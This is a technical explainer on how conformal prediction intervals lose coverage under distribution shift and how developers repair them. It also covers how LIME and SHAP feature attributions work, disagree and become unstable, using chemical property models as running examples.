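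Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. Even if the true coverage is 90% in every group, the measured coverage in groups of 20 test cases will differ from 90% by about 5 percentage points on average. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose a test that doesn't depend on choosing groups. They train a classifier to predict from the features alone whether the interval will contain the true value, then evaluate it on held-out cases. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better than predicting a 90% probability every time, so one that does better has detected inputs where coverage isn't 90%.

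The amount by which the classifier beats the constant answer is a lower limit on how far coverage deviates from its target. In a demonstration by Braun and colleagues, the coverage of plain conformal intervals was off by at least 7.6 points for the average input. If the classifier doesn't beat the constant answer, that is weaker evidence, because a better classifier or more test cases might still find a pattern.

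## When prediction intervals stop being reliable

The guarantee behind a conformal interval holds only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose the 99 calibration chemicals of the soil model are all pesticides, and a user applies the model to industrial chemicals, on which its errors are typically 1.5 times as large. A new residual is then more likely to rank near the top than anywhere else among the 100 places. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% intervals will contain the true half-life for only 73% of the industrial chemicals. If the errors are twice as large, coverage falls to 59%. The user can't detect this from the intervals, because their width is calculated entirely from the pesticides.

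Intervals can also stay narrow far from the training data, where predictions may be at their worst. C's interval is hardly wider than A's. Scaling the interval by a difficulty estimate, such as the disagreement among a random forest's trees, doesn't help if that estimate stops growing at the edge of the data. A chemical far outside the training set can then get an interval no wider than that of a chemical near the edge, even though its prediction could be wrong by any amount.

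### Intervals that widen and intervals that don't

When a shift makes predictions less accurate, the intervals may widen to match. Coverage then stays at 90%, and the user can see from the width that the model has become less informative. But the intervals may also stay the same or widen too little, in which case coverage falls and the user cannot detect this without measuring some true values.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) give an example of the second problem in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*. They predicted lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, for 4,200 molecules and built the intervals with conformalized quantile regression. They tested the model on molecules whose scaffold, the ring framework at a molecule's core, appeared nowhere else in the data. They varied only the calibration set, using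 either molecules with the same scaffolds as the training set or molecules with new scaffolds.

| Test molecules | Calibration molecules | Typical error | Average width | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.66 | 2.81 | 90.5% |
| New scaffolds | Training scaffolds | 0.78 | 2.67 | 84.1% |
| New scaffolds | New scaffolds | 0.78 | 3.08 | 90.4% |

From the first row to the second, the typical error rose by 19% while the intervals became 5% narrower, though the widths are not strictly comparable because the models were trained on different molecules. The last two rows use the same models and test molecules, so the whole difference in coverage is due to the calibration set.

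Shift does not always reduce coverage. Srivastava and Kassetty also classified molecules by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. In that task, coverage stayed above 90% on new scaffolds, even when they calibrated on familiar ones. By several measures, the molecules with new scaffolds were easier to classify, perhaps partly because more of them belonged to the majority class.

### Coverage inside and outside the domain

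Hosni and colleagues asked whether a domain check can identify the compounds for which uncertainty estimates are less reliable. They used random forests throughout, with aggregated conformal prediction for numerical properties and a cross-validated form of Venn-ABERS for classes. To get the conformal intervals, they split the data into training and calibration cases 20 times and took the median upper and lower limits. They set the target coverage at 68% because, if errors are normally distributed, such an interval extends one standard deviation on either side of the prediction, so its width is easy to compare with the typical error.

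The domain check was the three-neighbour test described earlier, applied to structural fingerprints. It used no measured values for the new compounds, so a chemist could apply it before testing any of them.

They concentrated on test sets that differ from the training data in the way new compounds do in practice:

- 12 toxicity targets from the Tox21 programme, with test compounds released later than the training compounds;
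- 12 classification targets from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, split by publication date;
- 21 numerical ChEMBL datasets, split so that compounds in different clusters were at least 0.3 apart in Tanimoto distance;
- two Syngenta datasets, each with four successive time points. One classified about 5,000 compounds by whether their half-life in soil exceeded 100 days, and the other contained about 22,000 measurements of logP, a measure of lipophilicity.

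A dataset on the potency of compounds against the enzyme COX-2 shows how a shift affects intervals. On a randomly chosen fold, the typical error was 0.74 log units, the average interval was 1.35 wide and coverage was 69%. On a fold made of separate clusters, the typical error was 0.93, the average width was 1.49 and coverage was 61%. The error grew by about 26% but the intervals widened by only 10%, so the widening reflected only part of the increase in error.

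For each test set, Hosni and colleagues compared compounds inside and outside the applicability domain. They used measures of the predictions, such as the typical error, and of the uncertainty estimates, such as coverage, interval width, and how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To test significance, they shuffled the inside and outside labels up to 1,000 times, counted how often this gave a difference as large as the real one, and corrected for the number of tests.

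The table shows the share of targets or time points for which results were worse outside the domain. Each range runs from the lowest share to the highest across the measures.

| Dataset | Predictions worse outside | Uncertainty estimates worse outside | Of all targets, uncertainty significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL classes | 67–83% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| Tox21 classes | 25–100% | 67–100% | 0% |
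| ChEMBL numerical | 85–100% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta soil half-life | 0–75% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Syngenta logP | 100% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

On the numerical ChEMBL data, average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside it in 75% of cases. Even inside the domain, average coverage fell short of the guaranteed 68% on every dataset, though it came very close on several. For logP, coverage inside the domain exceeded 68% at two of the four time points and nearly reached it at a third, while coverage outside the domain never exceeded 68%.

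These results are fairly consistent in direction, but the statistical evidence is weak. In the Tox21 tests, only 4 to 20 compounds fell outside the domain, and a percentage measured on ten compounds has a standard error of up to 16 points, so those tests could hardly have detected a difference. The Tox21 training sets are so diverse that large distances between neighbours are normal, and the domain check therefore flagged only 2–4% of the later compounds, compared with 57–96% in the ChEMBL classification tests.

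For numerical properties, Hosni and colleagues count a wider interval as a worse result, but intervals should widen when predictions are less accurate. A significant difference in width therefore doesn't by itself show that the intervals are unreliable. On the numerical ChEMBL data, width was the only uncertainty measure with significant differences after correction. For logP, the intervals were significantly wider outside the domain at all four time points, while the difference in coverage was significant at only one. The study therefore provides good evidence that intervals widen outside the domain and more tentative evidence that they don't widen enough.

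Of the significant differences, 6.8% showed better results outside the domain than inside it, slightly more than the 5.5% that the correction should allow. Hosni and colleagues attribute these unexpected results to chance. The conclusion also depends on the measure used. For one ChEMBL target, the typical gap between stated and observed probabilities was 0.12 on both the random and the later test set, but R², another measure of the same relationship, fell from 0.90 on the random set to 0.17 on the later one.

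### Can intervals replace a domain check?

Salz, Cordero Solano and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Uncertain*, decided against a similarity check for their model of half-lives in soil. They trained a Gaussian process on 6,309 measured half-lives of 867 pesticides and pesticide breakdown products. For each chemical, the model gives a mean and standard deviation for the log half-life, from which a user can calculate the probability that the chemical is persistent. For one breakdown product of a herbicide, the mean is 2.07 and the standard deviation 0.64. The 120-day threshold for persistence is 2.08 on the log scale, just above the mean, so the probability is 49%.

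In cross-validation, the actual coverage of the model's intervals differed from the stated coverage by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and the stated uncertainty rose with distance from the training data. Salz and colleagues conclude that users can trust the stated uncertainty even for chemicals poorly represented in that data, and that a similarity score would be harder to interpret and not statistically calibrated. However, they limit the model to organic molecules below a certain weight, and advise treating predictions with a standard deviation above 0.7, or about a factor of five, as too uncertain.

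This is a reasonable position for a Gaussian process, which calculates its uncertainty from similarity to the training cases. The 0.7 limit works much like a domain cut-off. Of 819 breakdown products without measured half-lives, 493 passed it.

Cross-validation on pesticides and their breakdown products tests the model's stated uncertainties only on chemicals of that kind. Salz and colleagues also tested the model on 25 other chemicals, including 12 pharmaceuticals and 7 industrial chemicals. Its typical error nearly doubled, from 0.79 log units in cross-validation to 1.46, though it still did slightly better than two established tools. Its average stated uncertainty rose far less, from 0.68 for the breakdown products to 0.75 for a large inventory of marketed chemicals.

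If the 25 chemicals had a stated uncertainty of about 0.75, their 90% intervals would extend 1.23 on either side of the prediction. If the errors were normally distributed with a typical size of 1.46, these intervals would contain only about 60% of the true values. This is a rough estimate, because the paper's main text does not give the stated uncertainties for these chemicals, and a few extreme or badly measured half-lives could account for much of the error. Still, the result does not support the claim that the uncertainties remain trustworthy far from the training data. With the usual settings, a Gaussian process's uncertainty also levels off there at a value fitted to the training data, so it can be too small if new chemicals vary more than pesticides do.

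Jeliazkova and colleagues argue more generally against distance scores, which depend on arbitrary choices of features and thresholds and cannot be compared across tools. Activity cliffs and noisy data can also make a prediction wrong close to the training set, so a high score gives no guarantee about the error, whereas a conformal interval has guaranteed coverage.

Two examples show what intervals add to a domain index. The weedkiller trifluralin has a perfect domain index of 1 in one model of liver toxicity, yet the 90% interval for its prediction covers about 60% of the range of the training values. The index does not reflect that uncertainty. For 2,3,4-trichloroaniline, the index in a model of toxicity to fish is 0, which would normally lead a user to discard the prediction. The model predicts the wrong class, but the prediction set contains only the two most toxic of the four classes,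 one of which is correct, so a regulator could still treat the chemical as hazardous to fish.

Their main evidence that intervals stay valid outside the domain is less convincing. Across VEGA's numerical models, coverage was 88.8% for compounds with a low domain index and 99.2% for those with a high one. They regard this variation as small, but a true value was 14 times as likely to fall outside the interval when the index was low (11.2% versus 0.8%). The domain index therefore contained information about reliability that the intervals had not captured.

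The 88.8% is probably also too favourable, because the figures combine test compounds with training compounds, for which errors tend to be smaller. Jeliazkova and colleagues then applied the intervals to about 500,000 chemicals from a US inventory. About half of the predictions for numerical properties had an index below 0.5, and only 1.8% had a high one. The intervals were wider at low index values, as they should be, but the researchers could not check coverage without measured values.

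They state that coverage may fall when exchangeability fails, and that wider intervals are a sign of this. The lipophilicity results contradict the second point, since the intervals there narrowed as the errors grew. Srivastava and Kassetty examined why and found that, on the new scaffolds, interval width correlated more strongly with the variation among the measured values of similar training molecules (rank correlation 0.31) than with novelty (0.18). After they allowed for that variation, the correlation with novelty dropped to 0.07. Yet the errors were more closely related to novelty, so the intervals gave it too little weight. For the blood-brain data, novelty was almost unrelated to error, so a separate novelty check would have added little.

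One compromise is to build distance into the interval, and Jeliazkova and colleagues suggest using existing domain scores to do this. Founti (2019), in *Uncertainty estimation for QSAR models using machine learning methods*, tried it on lipophilicity measurements. Widths based on distance to the training set had a correlation of at most 0.08 with the actual errors for each of three models. For two of those models, widths based on a second model trained to predict the errors had correlations of 0.25 to 0.38. The test compounds were chosen by a random split, so few of them were distant, which puts distance-based widths at a disadvantage.

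These results support keeping a separate domain check, although Jeliazkova and colleagues are right that the check alone gives little information about the size of an error. They call the two tools complementary. Hosni and colleagues suggest using the predictions and intervals only inside the domain, or treating everything outside it as maximally uncertain. That rule is cautious, and its drawback is greater when many useful predictions lie outside the domain.

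### Repairing intervals after a shift

A developer who knows that the cases have changed can try to restore coverage. The methods differ mainly in the data they need, from unlabelled new cases to a steady supply of true values.

#### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a case with features x is

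w(x) = (density of new cases at x) / (density of calibration cases at x)

Suppose that 80 of 100 calibration chemicals are pesticides and 20 are industrial chemicals, while 60% of the new chemicals are industrial. Each pesticide gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each industrial chemical a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The developer sorts the residuals as before, but instead of counting up to the 90th, adds up the weights until they reach 90% of the total. (The new case's own weight also counts toward the total, which makes the cut-off slightly stricter.)

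The method uses the features of the new cases but not their true values. It assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that cases with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption would fail if more of the new chemicals carried chemical D's unrecorded group. x1 and x2 might still be distributed exactly as before, in which case every weight would be 1. The method would then leave the intervals uncorrected, and they would miss the true value more often.

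The method also needs calibration cases of every kind that appears among the new ones. If only 5 of the 100 calibration chemicals were industrial, each would have a weight of 12, and a few residuals would largely determine the interval. The standard measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 50 in the first example and about 14 in this one. If the calibration set contained no industrial chemicals, no choice of weights could help.

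Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in 2019 that the coverage guarantee holds again when the weights are exactly right. In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. Developers often do this by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from calibration cases. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, a case that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

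In the simulations in *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), weighting restored average coverage when the spread of the features changed by 20%, a mild shift that left plenty of overlap. Weighting is harder with real molecules. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested several ways of estimating weights on five molecular datasets, using the 15% of molecules farthest from each dataset's centre as the new cases. Their own method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make the calibration set resemble the new cases on average, and caps each weight at 30. A selective version also drops the half of the new molecules that the calibration set represents worst.

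The table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Dataset | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
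| BBB (entry to the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting helped in most cases, but on the HIV data the classifier's weights made coverage considerably worse. On the BBB data, even the best method left a gap of 21 points. The selective version's results are not directly comparable with the others, because it makes no prediction for half the molecules. It adds a form of domain check to the interval, which is further evidence against treating the two as substitutes.

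*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) finds that estimated weights are fragile because unconstrained methods overestimate them where new cases are common and calibration cases are rare. It proposes capping the weights and raising the target coverage slightly to compensate. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports an experiment with five features in which errors in the estimated weights barely affected coverage, because most of the errors concerned features unrelated to the size of the residuals. The estimated weights still couldn't support a useful formal guarantee, because the largest was 36 and the safety margin it required exceeded the 10% allowance for misses.

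A developer can simplify weight estimation by using the model's output scores instead of all the features. According to *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), this can leave a bias, and measuring it requires either the full weights or true values for some new cases.

#### Recalibrating on new measurements

If the developer has true values for some new cases, they can repeat the calibration on those cases. This restored coverage in the lipophilicity experiment, and it also worked at other coverage targets. For 80% intervals, coverage was 73.6% with the old calibration molecules and 80.4% with the new ones.

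The improvement required 428 measured molecules with new scaffolds, drawn from the same pool as the test molecules so that the two sets were exchangeable. In a real project, the next batch may differ again from the one used for calibration. Hosni and colleagues cite three earlier studies that replaced random calibration sets with more recently tested compounds or with compounds from other clusters. This restored coverage partly or fully on some datasets, even though the calibration and test compounds came from different distributions.

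This kind of recalibration corrects only the average width. Conformalized quantile regression adds the same amount to every interval, so the molecules that had the narrowest intervals still have them afterwards. If the model was overconfident about one kind of molecule in particular, that kind will remain the least well covered.

Calibrating each class separately can help with part of this problem and doesn't need data from after the shift. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) classified molecules by whether they enter the brain and measured coverage for the rarer class. That coverage was only 64.8% on random splits and 61.3% when the test molecules had new scaffolds. Calibrating each class separately raised coverage on new scaffolds to 94.1%. With a single calibration for both classes, coverage ranged from 38% to 80% across ten scaffold splits, so a result from one split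 can be misleading.

New measurements also show whether recalibration is needed. Founti treats a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the expected and actual miss rates as a sign that exchangeability has failed. But with few new measurements, chance can produce such a gap.

#### Adjusting the width after each result

If true values arrive one at a time, the developer can adjust the width as they come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. Let α be the share of misses the user will tolerate, and α_t the share the method aims for at step t. After each result,

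α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α - miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. For 90% intervals with γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next α_t by 0.009, which widens the interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel out one miss.

This rule needs no assumption about how the data change. Adding up the steps shows that

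average miss rate - α = (α_1 - α_(T+1)) / (γT)

after T cases. If α_t falls below 0 the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, and if it rises above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. The right-hand side therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows. With γ = 0.01, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within about 1 point after 10,000. Larger steps tighten this bound but make the widths jump about more.

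The guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, so individual intervals can still be useless. Suppose the Chicago station had used the rule with 95% intervals and γ = 0.05. Two misses in a row at the start of the pandemic would have reduced α_t from 0.05 to -0.045, making the next interval infinite. The intervals would have stayed infinite for more than two weeks, because each hit adds only 0.0025 to α_t. The user would have learned quickly that the model had failed, but would have had no usable forecast until the developer retrained it.

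The station knows each day's passenger count by the next morning. For the soil model, a half-life of several hundred days can take months to measure, and the developer might issue hundreds of predictions before getting the first result. Most chemicals in a screening programme never get a measured half-life, so for them the rule would have no measurement to use.

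## Explaining which features produced a prediction

Without a measured half-life to compare with a prediction, a user can still examine how the model produced it. This is easy for the soil model, because anyone can read its formula, but nobody can read a neural network with millions of coefficients that way. For such models, developers can use the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, which work with any model because they use only its predictions for altered versions of the input.

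### How LIME works

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. The model itself may use quite different features.
2. Create many variations of the input by removing parts at random.
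3. Run the model on each variation.
4. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, exp(-D²/σ²).
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, if f is the model and w(z) the weight of variation z, LIME looks for a simple model g that minimizes

Σ w(z)·(f(z) - g(z))² + a penalty for complexity.

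In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

For numerical features, LIME can vary the values around the input instead of removing parts. For the soil model, this would give coefficients close to 0.4 and 0.2 for all four chemicals, because the model has the same slope everywhere. Each coefficient shows how much the prediction would change if that feature rose by one unit.

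The linear model may fit badly if the original model curves sharply even near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the variations and showing it to the user. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no patch of the image explains the label.

### How SHAP works

SHAP explains why a prediction differs from a baseline, which is the model's average prediction over a set of reference cases. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players in a game and the prediction as their winnings. The calculation runs as follows:

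1. Start from the baseline, as if the case's feature values were all unknown.
2. Reveal the values one at a time. After each one, work out the average prediction given what is known so far.
3. Credit each feature with the change that occurred when its value became known.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average each feature's credits.

The result is the Shapley value. For feature j out of M features, it is

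φ_j = Σ [ |S|!·(M - |S| - 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and j) - v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Every order starts at the baseline and ends at the prediction, so the credits always add up to the difference:

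φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M = prediction - baseline.

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and others call it completeness. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that combine it with two others. The first is that a missing feature gets zero attribution. The second is that a feature's attribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. The proof assumes that v(S) is already defined, and different definitions can give different Shapley values.

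With 20 features there are more than a million sets S, so calculating Shapley values exactly is often impractical. Lundberg and Lee show that a regression much like LIME's produces Shapley values if the variations are weighted in a particular way, and software can run this regression on a sample of the sets. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, including those built from decision trees.

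The choice of reference cases can change the explanation. Compared with the average training chemical, whose predicted value is 1.5 (32 days), x1 contributes -0.4 to chemical A's prediction and x2 contributes -0.2. If the user instead compares A with a group of chemicals whose x1 averages -1 and whose x2 averages 0, the baseline is 1.1. x2 still contributes -0.2, but x1 contributes nothing because A's x1 is typical of that group, although it is unusually low for a training chemical.

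For images, developers usually show attributions as a heat map in which brighter pixels contribute more to the prediction. The simplest kind is a saliency map, which uses the gradient, or the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up these rates along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. As with SHAP, the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction.

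### Two correct explanations of the same prediction

To calculate v(S), SHAP has to fill in values for the unknown features. Interventional (or marginal) SHAP draws these values from the reference cases without regard to the known features, while observational (or conditional) SHAP draws only values that tend to occur together with the known ones. The terms "marginal" and "conditional" here are unrelated to marginal and conditional coverage.

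Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the observational result for a linear model with two features. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ and their coefficients are b1 and b2, the attributions are

φ_1 = b1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(b2·x1 - b1·x2)
φ_2 = b2·x2 + (ρ/2)·(b1·x2 - b2·x1)

The interventional attributions are just b1·x1 and b2·x2. With the soil model's correlation of 0.6, the two approaches give:

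| Chemical | Prediction minus baseline | Interventional: x1, x2 | Observational: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.60 | -0.40, -0.20 | -0.34, -0.26 |
| B | +0.28 | +0.20, +0.08 | +0.18, +0.10 |
| C | -0.40 | -0.80, +0.40 | -1.16, +0.76 |
| D | -0.60 | -0.40, -0.20 | -0.34, -0.26 |

C shows where the difference comes from. Chemicals with an x1 of -2 have an average x2 of -1.2, so the expected prediction under observational SHAP is 0.46 once x1 is known. That gives x1 a credit of -1.04. C's x2 is actually 2, which raises the prediction to 1.1 and gives x2 a credit of +0.64. If x2 is revealed first, x2 gets +0.88 and x1 gets -1.28. Averaging the two orders gives -1.16 for x1 and +0.76 for x2.

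Both sets of values are correct. The interventional values describe what the model's formula does with C's features. The observational values describe how much learning each feature would change the prediction expected by someone who knows how the features are related. The two sets differ by 0.06 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.36 for C. The difference is largest for C because each of its features is far from what one would expect given the other.

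Neither set of attributions shows that C is outside the domain. Any chemical with an x1 of -2 gets an interventional attribution of -0.8 for x1, and any with an x2 of 2 gets +0.4 for x2, so both values also occur among ordinary chemicals. The observational values are larger, but there is no cut-off above which an attribution counts as suspicious. A user who calculated both sets might notice the gap between them, but calculating C's leverage is a more direct way to detect the problem.

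Either approach gives D the same explanation as A. The chemical group that makes D persist is not a feature, so it can't receive a share.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP values should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the features to their averages one at a time in that order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more, because it credits only features that the model uses. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one of them.

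Rozenfeld disagrees and considers the observational approach unsound because it treats every correlation as if one feature caused the other. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores, which is a serious drawback for someone checking what the model relies on. If x1 had a coefficient of zero in the soil model, A would still get -0.06 for it. But Chen and colleagues see a use for this. If a lender has removed a sensitive feature from a model, an observational attribution for that feature can show that other features are acting as proxies for it.

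A weakness of the interventional approach is that it can run the model on inputs outside the domain. To explain an ordinary chemical with an x1 of -2, it pairs that value with every x2 in the training set, including high ones, which creates inputs like C. This is harmless for a linear model, but with a flexible model, the explanation of a prediction inside the domain then depends partly on predictions outside it. In Rozenfeld's example, a dataset of ages and driving licences, the method would create records of children with licences.

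### What attributions can reveal

An attribution is most useful when it shows that the model relies on something a person can recognise as irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

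They then tested the classifier on websites about the two subjects, where its accuracy was only 57.3%. When they removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the websites. Calibrating probabilities on more newsgroup posts would not have exposed the problem, because those posts contain the same misleading words.

Attributions can also reveal errors in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on this dataset would look accurate in testing but fail on new patients. The correlation would be easy to miss in the raw data, but the identification number would stand out in a list of attributions.

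In other cases, only an expert can see that something is wrong. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* describes how attributions help chemists find models that succeed by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Experts can also misjudge an attribution. They may reject a real mechanism because it is unfamiliar, or accept an accidental one because it seems plausible. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* advises treating attributions as descriptions of the model or as hypotheses. Showing that a molecular fragment causes a toxic effect requires separate evidence, such as an experiment.

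In the best-known demonstration of LIME, from the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labeled an animal a wolf if the background was snowy or light. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background.

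| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment has historical importance, but as evidence it is limited. The sample was small, the students had all taken a course in machine learning, and the flaw was planted and easy to see. There was also no sound classifier for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people to tell good models from bad ones. (How explanations affect their users is a separate question with its own evidence.)

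### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. The same study compared six methods on four tasks, according to Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation between the orders.

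Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. Take a soil chemical with an x1 of 0 and an x2 of 1:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | +0.20 |
| Observational SHAP | -0.12 | +0.32 |

LIME ranks x1 first because the prediction is more sensitive to it, but interventional SHAP gives x1 an attribution of zero because this chemical's x1 is exactly average. Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements between methods to such choices, including the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the size of the neighbourhood. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

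Explanations can also disagree by chance, because LIME and the general form of SHAP both use random samples. Running either twice on the same prediction can give different numbers. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores the stability of explanations, with higher scores meaning more stable. For LIME on a German credit dataset, the score was 0.79 for a random forest and between 0.64 and 0.71 for three kinds of boosted trees, in which each tree is built to correct the ones before it. LIME scored lower than SHAP in every case.

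*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) cites studies in which adding slight random noise to an image changed the explanations produced by LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps.

### Instability under retraining

Retraining a model can change its explanations even if its accuracy stays the same. Elton describes networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Their heat maps changed between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

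Attributions to individual features are less stable when the features are correlated. In the soil model, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.27. If the developer refitted the model on fresh samples of 100 chemicals, each of A's two interventional attributions would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the order of the two features would almost never change. If the correlation were 0.95, that standard deviation would be 0.09, and about 12% of refitted models would give x2 the larger share. The sum of the two attributions would still have a standard deviation of only 0.03, because the data determine the total well but provide little information about how to split it.

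In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when two features are interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and place every feature above or below every other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, and income might be the top feature in about half of 20 retrained versions. The main reason a bank gives a rejected applicant could then depend on a random number used in training.

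Their rankings use each feature's average importance over many cases, so the 68% does not measure how often the explanation of a single prediction would change. The type of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same attribution method to different types of model and finds that it identifies different features as important, even when the models are similarly accurate. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that explanations from equally good models become more stable as the training set grows.

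Two models that rely on different features should have different attributions, and each attribution may describe its own model accurately. The instability is a problem for anyone who reads an attribution as a fact about soil chemistry or about the applicant.

### The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues

Many people use attributions to judge what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that they can't safely infer from a positive value that raising the feature would raise the prediction, or from a value of zero that the feature doesn't matter.

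The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose the prediction is x², and x has mean 0 and variance 1 among the reference cases. The baseline is then 1.

- At x = 1, the prediction is 1 and the SHAP value is 0. Yet the prediction is sensitive to x, with a slope of 2.
- At x = 0.5, the prediction is 0.25 and the SHAP value is -0.75. Yet raising x raises the prediction.

SHAP values correctly give the difference between each prediction and the average prediction. That difference depends on how the model behaves far from the input, which need not be related to the model's slope at the input.

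The main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property that attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. Some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
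2. The type of model is flexible enough to bend freely outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Now take any two ways in which a model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling with a feature. Suppose a user tries to tell them apart from the attributions alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of recognising the first and the second behaviour, each for the least favourable model. Then

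sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which a coin toss also achieves. In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input and bend the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they choose. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical attributions. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.)

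The theorem is about the worst case, and trained models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and sampled 20 test cases. They moved each feature's value up and down by as much as 10% of its range to measure how the prediction changed. They then checked whether the attributions could show which direction raised the prediction and whether the feature had a large effect.

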